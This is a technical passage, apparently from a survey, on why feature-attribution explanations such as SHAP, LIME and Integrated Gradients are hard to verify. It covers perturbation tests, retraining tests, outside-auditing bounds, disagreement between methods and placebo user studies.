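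Choosing a threshold raises the same difficulty. Suppose that flagging only very large attributions would cut the hit rate from 80% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5%. The probability that a flagged model uses the watermark would rise to 57%, so the stricter threshold would be well worth using. An analyst could discover this by testing thresholds on models whose use of the watermark was already known. Without such models, the analyst sees only that a stricter threshold produces fewer flags, which would also happen with random attributions.

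Choosing between methods also requires knowing how often each one is right, and those rates are missing. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses two methods to explain a neural network's prediction that one patient has diabetes. SHAP gives the patient's body mass index a negative attribution, as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients gives it a positive one. A doctor can see that the methods conflict but doesn't know how often either has been right. Published research offers limited help, because a third of roughly 300 papers introducing explanation methods evaluated them only with anecdotes. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares methods on synthetic tabular data and finds none that is best under all conditions. It warns that choosing a method by its reputation can produce explanations that sound plausible but are inaccurate.

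### Why the two problems compound

An attribution on a complex model has neither a routine check against the truth nor a proof that the method works. Either would make unreliable attributions manageable. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but forecasters learn how far to trust them by comparing each one with the next day's weather. Few people check a calculator's sums, because its design guarantees them for any ordinary numbers.

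The guarantees that do exist depend on the model. For instance, *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who knows a hidden model is a linear classifier and asks for a counterfactual explanation, the nearest input that the model would classify differently. The difference between the two inputs points in the direction of the model's weights, so a single explanation reveals whether the model uses a given feature. The auditor can draw this conclusion only because they know the model is linear.

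A user who has only the predictions and attributions usually can't tell whether a model is simple enough. The attribution of 1 fits both Model A and Model B, and good predictions don't show which kind of model produced them. For example, the outputs of $f = 2a$ and $g = 2a + 0.001\sin(10{,}000a)$ never differ by more than 0.001, so they would have almost the same accuracy on any set of loans. But the slope of $f$ is always 2, while the slope of $g$ varies between −8 and 12. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative about straight lines, but not about functions that stay this close to a straight line and may wiggle. A trained credit model may well be smoother than $g$, but the user would need evidence about the model to establish that.

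Hit rates from other models have the same problem. A method may have found 80% of the watermarks that researchers planted in their test models. The hospital can apply that rate to its own model only if it knows that the model resembles the test models in whatever way made the method work, and the attribution doesn't show this.

The theorems therefore allow a particular attribution to be right if the model is simple enough, but the user lacks the information needed to check whether the model is that simple. This problem is greatest for the models that people most want explained.

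### What outsiders can verify

Rejected applicants and the groups that represent them know less than the lender because they can't run the model. Each applicant has one decision and one explanation, but applicants could pool theirs to check the explanations, since the lender may choose ones that make it look good. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) gives the number of decisions they would need.

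They treat a local explanation as a region $R_x$ around the applicant $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model there. For example, a lender might explain a refusal by telling the applicant that it refuses people with an income below £30,000 and more than two open loans. The region contains everyone who fits this description, and the rule is "refuse". The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model $f$ disagree:

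$$L(x) = \Pr\big[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\big].$$

If the lender in fact accepts 15% of the people who fit the description, the local loss is 0.15. An auditor chooses the largest local loss to tolerate, $\gamma$. The explainability loss is the share of applicants whose explanations reach or exceed it:

$$L_\gamma = \Pr\big[L(x) \geq \gamma\big].$$

The last factor is locality, $\lambda$, the share of the population that falls in the smallest region. A small $\lambda$ makes auditing difficult because the auditor can test a rule only on people inside its region. If a region covers one person in a billion, a million decisions will almost certainly include nobody else from that region.

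Pooling weak evidence from many regions does not solve this problem. Suppose the auditor has one decision to compare with each rule. In one world, every rule is wrong for half the people in its region. In a second world, half of the rules are always right and the other half are always wrong. Half of the auditor's comparisons show a contradiction in both worlds, but with $\gamma = 0.3$, every explanation is bad in the first world and only half are bad in the second. The auditor needs at least two decisions per region to tell the worlds apart, because two decisions from the same region always agree in the second world and often differ in the first.

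Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg extend this construction so that even many decisions per region reveal nothing. Let $\varepsilon$ be the larger of two tolerances, one for error in the estimated share of bad explanations and one for slack in the threshold $\gamma$. They prove that for every auditor there is a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of decisions $n$ satisfies

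$$n \leq \frac{1}{2592\,\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-8\varepsilon}}.$$

The theorem requires tolerances below $1/48$, $\gamma$ below $1/3$, $\lambda$ below the square of the tolerance for the estimated share, and data that are not concentrated on single points. With tolerances of 0.01, about 12,800 decisions are too few if the smallest region covers one person in a million, and about 7.4 million are too few if it covers one in a billion.

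They also give an auditing procedure that works when the regions are large. It sets some decisions aside and uses the rest to check the explanations for them, region by region. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it needs at most

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

decisions, where $\varepsilon_1$ is the tolerance for the threshold and $\varepsilon_2$ the tolerance for the share. With a lenient $\gamma$ of 0.3, tolerances of 0.3 and 0.1, 95% confidence and regions that each cover at least a tenth of applicants, the full formula gives about 138,000 decisions. A large group of applicants working with a regulator might collect that many.

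The two bounds are far apart in absolute terms. For tolerances of 0.01, $\gamma = 0.3$ and a region of one in a million, the procedure's guarantee requires about 18 trillion decisions, while the other theorem shows that 12,800 are too few. The true requirement could be anywhere between these numbers, but the bounds do establish that it grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

The region an explanation covers can be very small. In one example, the data lie on three spheres of almost equal size, one inside another, and the model accepts everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. Suppose the explanation for a person on the outer sphere is a linear rule that applies within a ball around them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that either the rule is wrong for at least one in six people in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population,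 where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is fewer than one person in a billion.

This example and the lower bound don't combine into a single theorem, because the spheres example concerns linear rules in balls, while the hard cases in the lower bound use box-shaped regions with a constant answer. Real tabular data may also be easier to audit. Anchors, a method that gives a box-shaped region in which most decisions match the applicant's, tries to make the box as large as possible, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that outsiders can audit it when there are few features. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), which studies a related learning problem, supports their warning about small regions and applies directly to auditing explanations with a constant answer, as in Anchors.

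The bounds do not cover SHAP or other methods based on Shapley values. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg exclude them because it is unclear which region or rule a list of Shapley values corresponds to. SHAP is no easier to audit, though. If a lender discloses its scores and their average, outsiders can check that the SHAP values for each score add up to the difference between that score and the average. But if the difference is 5, values of 2 and 3 pass this check, and so do 5 and 0, so a lender could move the whole amount from postcode to income and still pass. Even for the methods the theorems cover, passing the audit is only a minimum requirement, because a rule can match the model's decisions throughout its region and still mislead people in other ways.

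### What "impossible" depends on

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing from decisions and explanations alone is impossible in many cases. Their conclusion applies to an auditor who can't choose which inputs to examine. Bilodeau and colleagues' results likewise limit what a user can infer from an attribution, but leave open what the user could learn by other means.

An auditor who can query the model can learn much more than one who cannot. Yadav and colleagues call a property of a model testable if it must be the same for any two models that give the same answer to every input. Whether a feature ever changes the model's decision is testable, and the auditor can check it by comparing the model's decisions on pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If at least 1% of all possible pairs would produce different decisions, about 300 random pairs are enough to find one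 with 95% probability. That number does not depend on how many features the model has, how local its explanations are, or whether anyone has computed an attribution.

The lender's own staff can run these queries at any time, so a failure stays hidden from them only while they rely on the attribution alone. But 300 pairs will often miss a feature that matters in one pair out of 10,000. Yadav and colleagues also assume that the provider answers truthfully. An outside auditor who sends queries through the lender must trust that the answers come from the model used for real loans.

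## Can tests on the model's outputs stand in for ground truth?

The monitoring test from the previous section resets highly ranked features to a baseline and measures how much the prediction changes. Researchers usually evaluate attribution methods with perturbation tests like this, which don't require a known correct attribution. A misleading attribution can pass, as with Model B, and the result also depends on how the tester alters the input.

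### Changing the input and measuring the output

Let $f(x)$ be the model's output, such as the probability of the class it predicts. Infidelity measures how badly an attribution $\phi$ predicts the effect of changing the input:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a change that the tester draws at random and subtracts from the input, and $\phi^\top I$ is the sum of each feature's change times its attribution. An infidelity of 0 means the attribution exactly predicts how much the output changes for every tested $I$.

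Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a set of features $R$, such as the two or three with the largest attributions:

$$\text{SUFF}(R) = f(x) - f(x^{R}), \qquad \text{COMP}(R) = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus R}).$$

The input $x^R$ keeps only the features in $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ keeps everything else. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the features in $R$ alone nearly reproduce the output, and a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the output falls when those features are removed.

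For images, researchers often use deletion and insertion curves instead. For a deletion curve, they replace pixels with baseline values, starting with the largest attribution, and record the probability of the predicted class after each step. For an insertion curve, they start from a blank or blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early, so a smaller area under the deletion curve and a larger area under the insertion curve are better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which optimises attributions directly for these curves, subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

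All of these tests work well on the model $2a + 3b$ at $a = 1$, $b = 1$. Attributions of 2 and 3 have an infidelity of 0 for any change to the inputs. Naming only $b$ gives a sufficiency score of 2 and a comprehensiveness score of 3, both better than the scores for naming only $a$. Restoring $b$ first gives outputs of 0, 3 and 5, which have a higher average than the 0, 2 and 5 from restoring $a$ first. However, the curves depend only on the order of the features, so attributions of 2 and 300 would score as well on them as 2 and 3.

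On a curved model, an attribution's infidelity depends on how the tester changes the input. For Model B at $x = 1$, SHAP gives 1 and the gradient is −2. If the tester resets $x$ to 0, the output drops by 1, so SHAP has an infidelity of 0 and the gradient has an infidelity of 9. If the tester instead raises $x$ by 0.1, the gradient has an infidelity of 0 and SHAP has an infidelity of 0.09.

Rawal and colleagues show that this is a general problem. For any test that compares an attribution's predictions with the model's responses to altered inputs, a researcher can get the best score by fitting a weighted sum to those same responses. LIME scores best under one choice of altered inputs, SHAP under another, and the gradient when the changes are very small. A good score may therefore mean only that the method and the test use similar alterations.

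### When either of two features is enough

Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two features is active, and 0 otherwise. Both features are active in the input, and removing a feature makes it inactive. An explanation names only the first feature.

Keeping only the first feature leaves the output at 1, so the sufficiency score is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible. Removing it also leaves the output at 1, because the second feature is still active, so the comprehensiveness score is also 0, the worst possible. If the model instead required both features to output 1, the same explanation would have the worst sufficiency and the best comprehensiveness.

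| Model | Features named | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | First | 0 | 0 |
| Either feature is enough | Both | 0 | 1 |
| Both features are necessary | First | 1 | 1 |

Both scores are accurate. In the model where either feature is enough, a user can correctly conclude from the explanation that the first feature could produce the output alone, but would be wrong to expect the output to change when that feature disappears. Real inputs often contain such duplicate evidence, for instance when a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "superb".

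Infidelity doesn't settle which attribution is right, because its ranking depends on which features the tester removes. A model's output can depend entirely on two features yet stay the same when either one is removed alone. If the tester removes one feature at a time, attributions of 0 and 0 get a perfect infidelity of 0, while SHAP, which gives each feature ½, gets ¼. If the tester removes both together, SHAP gets 0 and the zero attributions get 1.

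### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike the images in an ordinary training set. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the missing information or the image's unfamiliarity. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that removing pixels at random also changes predictions, so the paper measures how far each method's score is from the score for random removal.

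In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods applied to ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on over 2,000 images. They replaced the deleted pixels with zeros, average values, noise, shuffled patches and other baselines. The ranking of the methods depended so heavily on the baseline that a researcher could choose one to favour a particular method.

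The insertion ranking was much more stable across 11 baselines, but this stability is misleading. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that still resembled it. An insertion curve starts from an image with no content, so the methods that make the image recognisable again in the fewest steps score best.

Picard and colleagues also prove that the best method for a linear model can depend on the baseline. Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input are among the optimal methods if the tester replaces features with zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal if the tester adds random noise. For example, in the model $2a + 3b$ at $a = 2$, $b = 1$, setting a feature to zero changes the output by 4 for $a$ and 3 for $b$, but adding 0.5 to a feature changes it by 1 for $a$ and 1.5 for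 $b$.

An ideal baseline would remove information and keep the image ordinary. None of the existing baselines that Picard and colleagues tested did both, and those that removed more information produced stranger images. With most of these baselines, the network confidently predicted some class even when the whole image consisted of baseline values. Picard and colleagues propose generating, for each network, a baseline image that leaves the features in the second-to-last layer at zero. This improves the trade-off but makes the test depend on the model's internals.

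Attribution methods for language models can differ in how much text the tester ends up removing. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that the usual scores may penalise a method for this difference alone, and corrects for the expected loss of information before comparing methods. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat perturbation scores as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, because the scores depend on the baseline, the regions and the order of removal.

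### Retraining without the important features

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019, a test that avoids giving a model unfamiliar inputs. The tester computes attributions for the whole dataset, removes the highest-ranked pixels from each image, trains a new model from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method, because it suggests that the removed pixels contained the information needed for the task.

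However, the test measures the accuracy of the new model, while the attributions describe the old one. In the earlier example, the model computes $2a$ and ignores $b$, and $b$ always equals $a$ in the data, so a correct attribution names $a$. When the tester removes $a$, the new model learns to use $b$, and its accuracy does not fall. The correct attribution therefore gets the worst possible score, the same as an attribution that wrongly names $b$.

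In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) identify another distortion, caused by negative attributions. ROAR removes the largest positive attributions first, so features that count against the predicted class survive. Suppose stripes count towards "zebra" and against "tiger". The tester deletes the stripes from pictures of zebras but leaves them in pictures of tigers, and the retrained model learns that stripes mean tiger. If 60% of striped pictures show zebras and the rest show tigers, the removal raises the share showing tigers from 40% to 100%. The extended version of the paper (2025) gives the general argument for features that several classes share.

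Cai and colleagues tested the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three small image datasets, removing 90% of the pixels. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random removal, and Integrated Gradients came first on one dataset and last on another. When the researchers instead kept the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels and trained new models on those, Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets.

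Keeping features does not solve the problem with $2a$, since a new model trained only on $b$ would do as well as one trained only on $a$. One variant comes closer by freezing the original network's inner layers and retraining only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction. If the inner layers ignore $b$, retraining the final layer cannot recover the information in $b$. This variant is also about 100 times faster than full retraining.

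The results vary with the network, though. Cai and colleagues measured how much more accurate a network was when they kept the top-ranked pixels than when they removed them, averaged over different shares of pixels. On ImageNet photographs, Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet50 but only 3.3, little better than random, on Swin-T, a transformer. A version that averages over noisy inputs scored about 30 on both.

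Part of their case for the new tests is that the results match theory, which leads them to expect Integrated Gradients to beat the plain gradient. This is weak support, because researchers who accept a test for producing the ranking they expected can't then use it to confirm that ranking. Their tests also remove pixels by setting them to the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, and Picard and colleagues' results suggest that sharing a baseline with the test can favour a method.

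The shape of the removed region can also reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, so the new model can get the answer from the position of the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, trained a network on the holes alone, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

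Removing important pixels first and removing unimportant pixels first gave almost uncorrelated rankings of eight attribution methods when the holes were filled with a single colour. When Rong and colleagues instead filled each hole with a noisy average of its neighbours, the correlation rose to between 0.5 and 0.6. The rankings with and without retraining also became very similar, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.95, so Rong and colleagues recommend skipping retraining. Better filling makes the tests more consistent, but substantial disagreement remains.

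Retraining also can't check the explanation of a single prediction. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, points out that retraining measures whether a method selects informative features on average. A lender could learn that SHAP does well across its whole dataset and still not know whether the reasons it gave one applicant were right.

### The same output by another route

An altered image can restore the original prediction without restoring the computation that produced it. To show this, Zhang and McMillan (2025, *Beyond Output Faithfulness*) built an attribution method that searches directly for the sets of pixels that give the highest insertion curve. On ImageNet with ResNet50, it scored 0.849 on insertion, while the best established method in their comparison scored 0.566.

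They then tested whether the score depended on the network's original computation. For each unaltered image, they switched off internal channels one by one, each time choosing the channel whose loss hurt the prediction most, until the probability of the predicted class fell below half its original value. They repeated the insertion test with those channels off. On ResNet50, the established methods kept between 38% and 46% of their scores, but the optimised method kept 82%. It kept 79% on VGG16, an older network. Switching off the same number of random channels barely affected any method. The optimised method's pixels were therefore producing the right class largely through channels that had mattered little to the original prediction.

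Even when it started from a completely black image, the optimisation made convolutional networks predict a requested class between 93% and 100% of the time.

On ImageNet, the optimised method did worse on the deletion curve than every established method, which was some warning. But combining the insertion and deletion curves does not remove the problem. On ResNet50, the optimised method's insertion score minus its deletion score is 0.64, while no established method gets more than about 0.42.

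Zhang and McMillan largely prevented this behaviour by blocking changes that pushed the network's internal activity further from its original values. The restricted method still had an insertion score of 0.590, and its success rate on black images fell to 0.1%.

The optimised method is an extreme case, because most attribution methods do not search for a high test score. The evidence is also less clear for transformers. On one transformer, the optimised method kept 45% of its score after the researchers masked the supporting image patches, while two established methods kept 46% and 47%. Zhang and McMillan's measures rank methods but have no threshold for certifying an attribution as faithful. They do show that a high insertion score can occur with a different internal computation, which is worth checking for whenever researchers optimise attributions for the curves.

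### Eight criteria in one form

Since the scores disagree, a tester has to decide which one to use. Shanklin and colleagues show the choices involved by writing eight criteria in the same three-part form: the altered inputs to compare with the original, the way to judge the model's output on each, and the rule for combining the judgements into one number.

| Criterion | What the tester does | Result that counts as good |
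|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Makes random changes to the input | Attributions predict the change in output |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replaces random sets of features | Larger total attributions go with larger falls in output |
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the named features | Output falls |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Disturbs features in order of rank | Output falls early |
| Prediction gap on important features | Perturbs the top-ranked features | Output changes a lot |
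| Sufficiency | Keeps only the named features | Output stays high |
| Insertion area | Restores features in order of rank | Output rises early |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Perturbs the remaining features | Output hardly changes |

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict, using a model with four binary features. The output is 20 when all four are on, and removing one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Switching on a feature never lowers the output, so the conflict does not require an erratic model. They compare three attributions, computing sufficiency and comprehensiveness from the two highest-ranked features of each, and infidelity by removing one feature at a time.

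| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each criterion, and any two criteria rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. For example, infidelity ranks the attribution 12, 3, 2, 1 above 2, 4, 3, 1, and sufficiency reverses them. This happens because the features work in combination. Removing the first feature lowers the output more than removing any other, but the first and second features alone produce an output of only 1. The proof shows that such reversals can happen but does not estimate how often they happen on trained models.

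Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single criterion is correct, because faithfulness is incompletely specified until someone fixes a use for the explanation. They also consider whether the disagreement comes from rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or from different errors in measuring the same quantity. Neither fits the eight criteria well. All eight judge an explanation by the model's outputs on comparison inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. The rewritten forms also reproduce the original rankings exactly, so the criteria differ in the quantity they define, not only in how precisely they measure it.

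They also argue that an explanation does not determine how people should read it. A reader can take a list of features to mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. In the model where either feature is enough, naming the first feature is true if the reader takes it to mean that the feature is enough, but false if they take it to mean that the output depends on it. An auditor should therefore choose a criterion based on what the reader will conclude from the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues' study of US credit refusals shows that the setting can determine some of these choices but not others.

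This account explains the disagreement well, but it does not make the tests reliable. An auditor with good reasons to choose sufficiency must still decide what replaces the removed features, and the altered inputs may be strange. The account also covers only tests that leave the model unchanged, which excludes ROAR. When the use is specific enough, running the model on altered inputs may answer the question better than an attribution does, as Bilodeau and colleagues found for questions about feature changes.

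### Predicting the output from the named features

Rawal and colleagues' framework, AXE, treats an explanation as good if its highest-ranked features are the ones that best predict the model's output. It tests this without altering inputs. For each prediction, AXE takes the top $n$ features and finds the $k$ data points closest to the input on those features alone. It then estimates the prediction from the model's predictions for these neighbours. The score is the share of estimates that match the model's predictions. The idea comes from user studies in which useful explanations helped people predict what a model would do.

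For the patient in the previous section's diabetes example, SHAP scored 1.0 on AXE, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. But AXE ranks features by the size of their attributions and ignores the sign, so the doctor can't use it to find out whether body mass index counted for or against diabetes, the point on which SHAP and Integrated Gradients disagreed.

AXE's best result is on models designed to hide which features they use. A developer can build a model that uses race on every realistic input but a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates, so the attributions name the harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues tested whether each criterion scored the accurate explanation above the false ones in ten such cases, using data about credit and criminal justice. AXE did so in all ten. The prediction gap on important features failed in three, and the prediction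 gap on unimportant features failed in seven. Both prediction gaps rely on artificial inputs, so a model built to mislead users of LIME or SHAP can distort these scores too.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, apply these results to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make similar predictions by different means. They conclude that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because a feature can predict a model's output without the model using it.

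In the ten cases, explanations naming the protected attribute scored between 0.96 and 1.00, and those naming a harmless feature scored between 0.68 and 0.77, although the models ignored the harmless features on real data. AXE detected the false explanations because the harmless features were worse predictors of the models' outputs. If a lender's false explanation named a postcode that closely tracked race, it could score almost as well as the accurate one. If $b$ always equals $a$ and the model uses only $a$, explanations naming either feature get exactly the same score.

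AXE can also underrate a feature that the model uses. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is active, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither feature alone predicts the output better than chance, so with $n = 1$ an explanation naming either one scores about 0.5.

Rawal and colleagues restrict AXE to real data because, they argue, the explanation of a real prediction should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur. This restriction also protects AXE from the deception. But when $a$ and $b$ are always equal in the data, models that compute $2a$, $2b$ and $a + b$ give the same output for every real input, so AXE gives any explanation the same score for all three. Only an input where $a$ and $b$ differ can show which features a model uses.

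## Do agreement between methods or a sensible-looking result show that an attribution is right?

Comparing an attribution with one from a second method is easier than computing infidelity or a deletion curve. Checking whether the highlighted features make sense is easier still. Researchers also scramble the model and see whether the attribution changes. These three checks can expose some bad attributions, but a wrong attribution can pass all three.

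### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they usually meant that the methods put different features at the top, or gave the top features a different order or sign. They rarely meant that the numbers differed, since 24 of the 25 thought that numbers from different methods aren't directly comparable.

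Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the top $k$ features of two attributions. Suppose one method's top four reasons for a loan refusal are debt (+), income (−), age (+) and job tenure (−), and another's are debt (+), income (+), job tenure (−) and postcode (+). Three of the four features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Debt and income have the same rank in both lists, and debt and job tenure have the same sign, so rank agreement and sign agreement are both 0.5. Only debt has the same rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. The other two measures compare how the methods order a set of features that the user chooses. One is the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

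They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. On a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. On a news classifier, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on the unit being scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

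Feature agreement was somewhat higher than most of the other measures for the defendants, partly because the data had seven features and the researchers compared the top five. Any two top-five lists must share at least three features, and two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

Methods can also disagree because they measure different things, not because one is wrong. On the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how quickly the output changes with each feature, while the second measures how much each feature contributes to the output. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline, a way of handling missing features and the other choices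 that define what they compute. The gradient and KernelSHAP don't share these choices, so there is no reason to expect them always to agree.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to how they fill in missing features and how they divide the effect of an interaction. In one of its examples, a feature enters the model as $2x_4$, with no interaction. A method that infers missing features from the known ones still adds a non-linear term, because $x_4$ is correlated with another feature.

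If a user gets contradictory answers to the same question from two attributions, the disagreement is evidence of failure. One data scientist told Krishna and colleagues about a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against refusal. If the question is whether the bankruptcy made refusal more likely than it would have been for an average applicant, the two answers can't both be right, but the conflict doesn't show which is wrong. With Model B, the gradient was right about a small increase in $x$ and SHAP was right about the difference from the baseline, which are different questions.

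Comparing attributions across models is even weaker evidence. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different models and finds that models with the same predictions can get different attributions. Those models may reach their predictions in different ways, as in the ranking flips between retrained models with correlated features, so all the attributions could be correct.

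Practitioners have no reliable way to settle these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of attributions for the same defendant and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and the gradient multiplied by the input only 7% of the time. Their most common reasons were that one method was inherently better, because of its theory or its more recent paper (33%), and that one result matched their intuition (32%). Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring something such as fidelity to the model.

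### When methods agree

Agreement between methods doesn't show that an attribution is right. For Model B, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME all give an attribution of 1, and only the gradient differs. An applicant who followed the majority would raise $x$, which would lower the output.

How strongly agreement between methods supports an attribution depends on how often each method is right and whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two methods each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree they are right 84% of the time. If they always fail on the same inputs, they always agree and are still right only 70% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they share is right just 31% of the time. A lender knows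 neither how often its methods are right nor how often they fail together. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, which is good reason to expect shared failures.

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies models that detect floods in radar images, also concludes that no single explanation should be trusted without more checks when methods strongly disagree, and that methods that agree closely can still all be wrong.

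Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between explanation methods as something to control during training. Such training might make the model simpler, and the methods could then agree because they are all correct. But they could also agree because they share an error, and you can't tell which from a high agreement score alone.

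### Placebo explanations

A third of the answers in Krishna and colleagues' study relied on intuition. Researchers can directly test how well a convincing appearance indicates that an explanation is right by giving people explanations that contain no information, like placebos.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran such a test with 796 people recruited online. In each of ten rounds, participants saw attributions for two models that predicted Airbnb prices and chose the one they thought would be more accurate. The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the correct choice. Some participants saw SHAP values, and others saw the workings of ridge or lasso regression, two kinds of weighted-sum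 model that serve as their own explanation. The placebo group saw random numbers in the same style of bar chart.

| Explanation | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 8 sparser features added | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

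Overall, people given random numbers did about as well as people given the actual workings of a simple model. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants who learned nothing from the bars may have chosen the model with the smaller error shown on the screen. That rule gives the right answer in five of the ten rounds with 19 features and six of the ten with the added features, very close to the placebo group's results. SHAP beat the placebo on the larger set of features, so its charts probably carried some useful information there. However, the study measured whether novices could pick the better model, not whether they believed the explanations.

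In a later experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) measured satisfaction as well as performance. They divided 189 people into three equal groups and had them choose the best age for imaginary Americans to claim their pensions. After each practice question, one group read a useful reason, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later. A second group read a placebo that restated the answer, and the third read nothing. On the test that followed, the average error was 2.52 years for the group with useful reasons, 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group with no explanation. Yet the useful-reason and placebo groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

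These explanations were written, and the placebos were empty rather than false. The placebo effect was also limited, since people who read placebos were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who read nothing. Baer and colleagues' misplaced heat maps are closer to a failed attribution, and many people who saw them also felt that they understood an AI whose answers they could barely predict.

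Experience may not remove the problem. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. They compared eight versions of Shapley values with a no-explanation control. None of the versions made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the reviewers more confident. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found a similar pattern using language models in place of human readers. Written summaries of SHAP values raised the models' confidence but not their accuracy, and the researchers used a placebo control to trace the rise to the presence of text rather than its content.

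People make the same mistake with images. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of heat maps, found that the maps led people to assume the AI was correct even when it was not. A strange result also doesn't show that an attribution is wrong. LIME's attribution to the word "Posting" looked absurd, but it accurately described how a bad classifier worked.

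### Scrambling the network

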